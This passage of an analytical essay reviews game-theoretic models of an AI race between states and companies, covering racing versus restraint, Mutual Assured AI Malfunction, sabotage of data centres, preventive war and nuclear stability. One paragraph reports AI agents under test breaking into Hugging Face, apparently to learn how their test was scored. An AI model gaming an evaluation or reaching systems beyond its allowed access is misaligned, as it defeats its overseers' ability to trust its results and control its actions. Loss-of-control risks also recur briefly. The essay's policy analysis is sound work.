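Tan's cancellation also occurs in this game. Once one country has accelerated, both incur c whatever the other does, so c drops out of the other's choice and it accelerates too. Tan says the two papers describe different moments, since Abraham and colleagues consider countries that have not yet begun to race, whereas Tan assumes that the rival is already racing. That is a large assumption. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch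 up, and the heads of several rival American companies soon voiced support. Voicing support is easy, but it is some reason to doubt that every developer will race whatever the others do.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. If c is 0.1, the temptation is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the countries can both stay at the normal pace as long as that pace earns them at least 0.022 more per round before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would. At a 50% chance, the normal pace has to earn them at least 0.2 more. Restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer, much as Tan predicts. It may be hard at any time, because a developer that releases better products sooner will often earn more.

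The other RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most growth but both countries choose to sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons," repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

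### What holding back achieves

These conclusions differ mainly because the games make different assumptions about what a side achieves by being careful when its rival is not.

| Game | If one side is careful while the other races | Which side takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The careful side loses unless its lead is large enough | The leading side, to avoid being overtaken |
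| Roussel and colleagues | The careful side may still win, and its AI is then safe | Only the trailing side in Subversion, otherwise both or neither |
| Tan | The danger is the same | Both |
| Abraham and colleagues | The danger is the same | Both or neither |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The danger falls if the leading side is the careful one | The leading side, if it goes too far ahead of safety research |

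Roussel and colleagues' "pause" is closer to careful development than to a halt, since a paused side can still build superintelligence and usually does so first if it starts well ahead. If a leading side really stopped, its 62% chance of winning would eventually fall. In Gan's example, its lead would last a year.

Fudenberg and Koh study companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their game, the danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, so a trailing side adds no danger by racing until it catches up. The leading side can therefore slow down, let its rival catch up, and then advance with it at the speed of safety research.

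Suppose progress at full speed would raise a company's profits by 40% a year, equal progress by its rival would lower them by 20%, and safety research moves half as fast as AI can. Suppose also that the danger is constant once AI is ahead of safety research. If that danger is below about 10% a year, only racing is stable, and if it is above 20%, only this kind of restraint is. Between 10% and 20%, both are stable, but restraint breaks down if companies can hide their newest models for too long, because a company could then build a large lead before its rival responded.

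In this game, only the most capable AI in the world can cause a catastrophe, so the trailing side's gamble is harmless while that side is still behind. The gamble is dangerous in Roussel's game because a weaker but badly tested system can also cause a catastrophe, and the leading side's caution protects nobody from its rival's mistakes.

It also matters whether the danger ends when one side wins. In Gan's example, full-speed development is very dangerous, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both sides race. If the first side to finish can prevent any later accident, a 12-month pause by the leading side alone lowers this to 29%, close to the 27% from a joint pause. After a 24-month joint pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the first to finish ends the danger, but 79% if the other side carries on and finishes too. Roussel and colleagues also assume the race stops at the first success,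 but they acknowledge that a real loser might keep building.

In most of these games, delay also carries no penalty. In a comment under the online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author points out that both sides may prefer racing to pausing together if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing and the chance of catastrophe is very low. A government that expects AI to cure diseases or rescue its economy could reasonably prefer to race without wanting to dominate anyone.

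The least certain part is perhaps how much speed a side gains by cutting safety. In Gan's calibration, a developer at full speed uses 50% of its computing power to improve its AI and 5% for safety. Because returns diminish, moving the entire safety share to research would speed up progress by only about 5%. That would hardly help a trailing side with a fraction of its rival's chips.

Skipping tests before release could save much more time. Suppose proper testing takes four months. A trailing side that is three months behind could skip it and deploy a month before a careful leader, while one that is six months behind would still come second. A leader that knows the size of its lead can therefore spend about that long on testing without being overtaken.

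## Sabotage, deterrence and restraint between AI powers

A trailing side may still be able to stop the leader from building superintelligence, since hacking into a data centre costs far less than building an equivalent one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that great powers will sabotage any rival that seems about to gain lasting dominance through AI, and argues that this prospect should deter states from trying. It calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

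Mutual assured destruction rests on a threat to retaliate, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) rests on a threat of preventive attack. In most of the earlier models, the leading side attacked to stop a trailing rival from overtaking it. With AI, the leading side may be the one about to become much stronger, so the trailing side has the motive to attack.

MAIM depends on four premises: a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, the state could detect it in advance, sabotage could stop it, and the sabotage would not start a larger war. Critics disputed all four during 2025, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replied to them that September.

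### A threat to survival

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of dominance that a state might gain over its rivals. At the first, it has weapons that subdue them without touching their nuclear forces, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure. At the second, it can defeat their nuclear forces too, for instance by finding every submarine. They expect either to come from an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

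The policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that the United States and China are probably only months apart, which is too close for either to dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. If progress became ten times faster, three months would bring as much progress as 30 months at the old pace. The advantage would last only until the trailing side started its own recursion or stole the leader's models. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney adds that stolen models might not be enough for a side with far fewer chips to run them on.

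A rival's project could also be dangerous because the rival might lose control of it. This makes the premise easier to accept, since a state could fear an accident even if it fully trusted its rival's intentions. But the same fear is a reason for a state to stop its own project.

Governments must also believe in the danger before they act on it. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, so they need little persuading. That is true of preparing an attack, but a government would need a much stronger reason to carry one out against a nuclear power.

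### Seeing the project in time

Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much power and emit so much heat, but it is much harder to find out what the computers inside are doing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that external signs alone could show whether a site's work is civilian or military.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to expect trouble with deterrence. Counting chips and data centres can miss better algorithms. A breakthrough may come too fast for anyone to respond. The work is spread over many laboratories. Spying on a project can also look like stealing from it, and may well be both. Arnold's example of a missed algorithmic advance is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much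 less infrastructure than leading American models needed, and senior American officials said it surprised them.

Mistaken alarms may be the larger problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun a recursion, and that a government's intelligence agencies would detect a real one 80% of the time and wrongly report one 10% of the time when there was none. About seven in ten reports would then be false, by the same calculation as for missile warnings. A government that acted on every report would mostly sabotage projects that posed no immediate danger.

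Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that, according to most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, not the days or weeks that David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested. They are right that MAIM doesn't cause the poor visibility, but a government with a sabotage plan ready may act on a false report that it would otherwise have spent another month checking.

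Inspection could help if it revealed little beyond compliance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project obeys the agreed limits, though they call the idea speculative. This would ease Coe and Vaynman's dilemma about what inspectors learn, but both sides would have to trust the inspecting system.

### Whether sabotage would stop anyone

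Hendrycks and colleagues describe possible attacks in order of escalation, starting with spying and then covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Defending against these attacks would be hard. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival could also sabotage the data centre during construction.

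Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat is believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise weak security at AI companies and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. Both points could be correct, because missiles probably can't shut down a whole industry, but a hacker might well ruin an important training run.

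Even effective sabotage may not deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND pointed out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence would raise the leading side's share of the prize from 0.8 to 1, and the project costs 0.02. If sabotage stops the project with probability m, racing is worthwhile when

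(1 − m) × 0.2 > 0.02.

The leading side therefore races unless sabotage is at least 90% likely to succeed. AI companies also sell their models along the way. If those sales covered the cost of the project, only sabotage that was certain to succeed would deter the leading side. If successful sabotage also did another 0.2 of damage to other targets, a 45% chance of success would be enough to deter it, but damage on that scale is also more likely to start a war.

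Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. They still expect MAIM to deter, because they doubt that any state would seek dominance at all costs against such resistance. Sabotage seems more likely to slow a race than to prevent one.

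The leading side could threaten to sabotage the trailing side's AI in return. But as Karl Mueller of RAND notes in the same collection as Brundage, a state that is losing the race may be happy to accept a loss if its opponent loses something more valuable. If sabotage set both sides back a year, the trailing side would lose less than the leader.

### Keeping the attack small

A limited attack is more likely to stay limited if both sides know what provoked it and what would come next. Critics say AI development has no clear line that would justify an attack. Delaney describes how a leading side could exploit this by adding computing power in steps, none alarming enough to provoke a response.

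Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated AI research is clear enough to serve as a red line, and that deterrence can survive some vagueness. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on American infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. However, the move from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them may be gradual and hidden, unlike a sudden blackout that everyone notices.

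Attribution is another difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can tell who carried it out, and that a small attack can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a warning works only if the victim knows that someone attacked, who it was and why. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. An engineer who sees a run fail may therefore blame a software bug, and a government that suspects an attack may blame the wrong country.

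A cyberattack may not be the work of any country. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored, according to an investigation by METR. A similar break-in at a sensitive laboratory during a crisis could easily be mistaken for an enemy attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose putting large data centres far from cities, as governments did with missile silos, to reduce the damage from a misjudged strike. That would save lives, but it wouldn't settle how a nuclear power would respond to missiles landing on its territory.

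Delaney estimates the probability of each step in a version of the whole argument where the United States is ahead. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three steps hold is therefore about 25%. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points would make it 15%, and raising each by ten would make it 39%. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how an argument can probably be wrong even when each step looks likely.

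### The beliefs that lead to an attack

The risk of preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders expect AI to do. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked which conditions would push a state towards preventive war over AGI. According to the finding quoted in Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, the odds rise if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and rise further if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last.

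Each belief affects what the trailing side would risk to stop its rival. Suppose domination by the leading side would be 3 worse for it than staying independent, and nuclear war would be 12 worse, as in the earlier example of nuclear bargaining. Let g be the chance that the leading side's project ends in domination if nobody interferes, and s the chance that sabotage stops it. The trailing side gains from sabotage if the risk of nuclear war is below

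3gs / [12 − 3g(1 − s)].

With s at 50%, a government will accept a risk of about 1% if it sees a 10% chance of domination, and about 13% if it sees a 90% chance. Belief in a decisive advantage raises g directly. Belief in a lasting lead also raises it, because a trailing side that expects to catch up in a year has less to fear. Faster progress gives the trailing side less time to try milder measures first.

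Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. One reason may be that the most dangerous case requires several beliefs at once. If four beliefs were independent and each had even odds, all four would coincide one time in 16, though in practice someone who holds one is more likely to hold the others. Mueller, who has written with Burdette on the subject, adds that leaders tend to avoid large known risks and that the harm from a war between great powers is obvious. He sees no reason for deterrence to work less well over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

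They also find that states are more likely to go to war to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The leading side would then be the attacker, as it usually is. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what AGI could do and might have better means of attack, while a state without it would be risking war on the basis of a forecast. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, also considers both motives.

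Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are also unsure that preventive war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall et al. think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

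Public statements give some idea of what the two governments believe. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promising that the United States will keep its lead. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although its national strategy aims for world leadership in AI by 2030. If that is right, China, as the trailing side, does not currently hold the belief that would make it most dangerous, but Trump is publicly promoting that belief. Mueller advises a leading side not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it, but concedes that companies seeking investors influence expectations more than the government does and have good reason to raise them.

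Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs used to justify racing also count against it. A government may race because it believes that superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. It should then expect its rival to reason the same way, which would give the rival grounds to fight before the project succeeds. If superintelligence would not be decisive, there is less need to race.

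The rival in this argument has a motive for sabotage, but it also needs a method that works. Even with g at 90%, if sabotage had only a 10% chance of working, the trailing side in the example would accept only a nuclear risk below 3%. A leading side could therefore believe that superintelligence is decisive and still expect no attack. That expectation depends on the rival recognizing that an attack is unlikely to work, and on nobody finding a better method.

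### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still protect China and the United States from conquest. To escape the threat of retaliation, a state with advanced AI would need either a strike that destroyed its rival's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them, and he thinks neither is likely. If he is right, the two countries would have much less to fear from each other's AI.

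A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. With a 99.9% chance for each launcher, the overall chance rises to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that the attacker loses at least one city. More fundamentally, Fearon argues that the attacker couldn't know which figure was right, because the attack would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Even a very capable AI would have no data for estimating the chance of success.

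The defender can also respond by adding decoys, choosing routes at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, a country could put its missile submarines in a large lake, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow. Against a missile defence, it could use weapons that change course in flight, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

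Fearon acknowledges that AI could improve a first strike without making it reliable, and that the countermeasures might create new dangers. His argument also applies better to conquest than to loss of influence, since a country could keep its territory and government while losing most of its trade, allies and power abroad.

Fearon doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence we can't yet conceive of, and prefers to ask what it couldn't do. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat may be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives a government little help in deciding what to prepare for. The limits Fearon identifies (untested plans, missing information and an opponent who adapts) also don't depend on how clever the attacker is.

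Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect of it. The collection's editors add that a state could attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was impossible. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that unfounded fears could make states quick to fire in a crisis. In the earlier example, protecting a side's weapons raised its critical risk from 29% to 67%. A government that wrongly thought its submarines had become visible would act on the 29% figure.

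Fearon agrees with Mueller that mutual fear in a crisis is a more likely danger than a planned first strike, and both would want governments to make nuclear forces harder to destroy. Mueller's argument also implies that a government must be convinced its forces are safe, which may be difficult when the supposed threat is a secret program on someone else's computers.

### Making an attack less tempting

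Several proposals try to lower the danger without relying on sabotage. The table applies them to the trailing side in the example, starting from a 90% chance of domination and a 50% chance that sabotage works. The size of each change is invented.

| Proposal | What it changes | Change in the example | Nuclear risk the trailing side would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 13% |
| AGI Rideout, protecting the AI industry | Vulnerability | Sabotage works 10% of the time | 3% |
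| AGI Rideout, countering AI-enabled weapons | The winner's prize | Chance of domination falls to 30% | 4% |
| Mutual restraint and assurance | The loser's prospects | Coming second costs 1 instead of 3 | 4% |
| Faster, more open development | Visibility | Rival knows whether the danger is real | 14% if it is, none if it isn't |
| Distinguishable military AI | Visibility | Same, for weapons only | Same, for weapons only |

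In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to withstand any outcome of the AI race, rather than aim to win or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy's main attraction is that the United States could begin without China's agreement.

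Making AI projects resilient to attack conflicts with MAIM, which depends on their staying exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They fear that a heavily protected project would look like a bid for dominance. This seems a stronger objection to burying one enormous data centre than to spreading ordinary ones over many sites with spare power supplies. But if the main danger is an AI that escapes control, resilience has a real drawback, because it makes a runaway project harder for anyone to stop.

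Mazarr favours mutual restraint and assurance, along with resilience. Restraint would limit what either side tries to gain, and assurance would make coming second more bearable. But this faces a commitment problem, because a state that had won could ignore its earlier promises. Delaney suggests that the United States could build a rule into its AI models against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and have them block attempts to create a model without the rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a tight constraint. Mueller advises offering benefits that continue only while both sides behave well. This may be more practical, at least until one side no longer needs anything from the other.

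Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but can't judge how close their rivals are. She would shorten this period by developing AGI faster, while sharing enough about test results and computing power for others to follow progress. She also hopes that AGI could help governments predict how a rival would react in a crisis. Brundage, writing in the same collection, considers speed itself dangerous because developers in a hurry cut corners on safety.

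Kreps's argument seems to depend mostly on openness. In the worked example, a long project became less dangerous when the rival received news of it and more dangerous when the rival heard nothing. By that reasoning, a slow project that others can follow would be safer than a fast secret one. But if openness revealed that the leading side was about to dominate, it would remove the doubt that had been holding the trailing side back.

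Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian and military AI look almost the same, so inspectors would have to see valuable secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example with digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the launchers remained above ground, so observers could easily distinguish them.

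The proposal suits AI in drones or cruise missiles better than a race to superintelligence. A system that does AI research could matter more than any weapon, yet it would need no military label because it is not itself a weapon. A state planning to use such a system for domination would also have the most reason to leave the label off. Vaynman and Volpe assume that no major power will get far enough ahead for this to matter much, an assumption Hendrycks and colleagues dispute.

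Some measures would fit almost any of these plans. Mueller singles out the ability to trace a covert attack to its source, which threatens nobody and would make a government less likely to retaliate against the wrong country.
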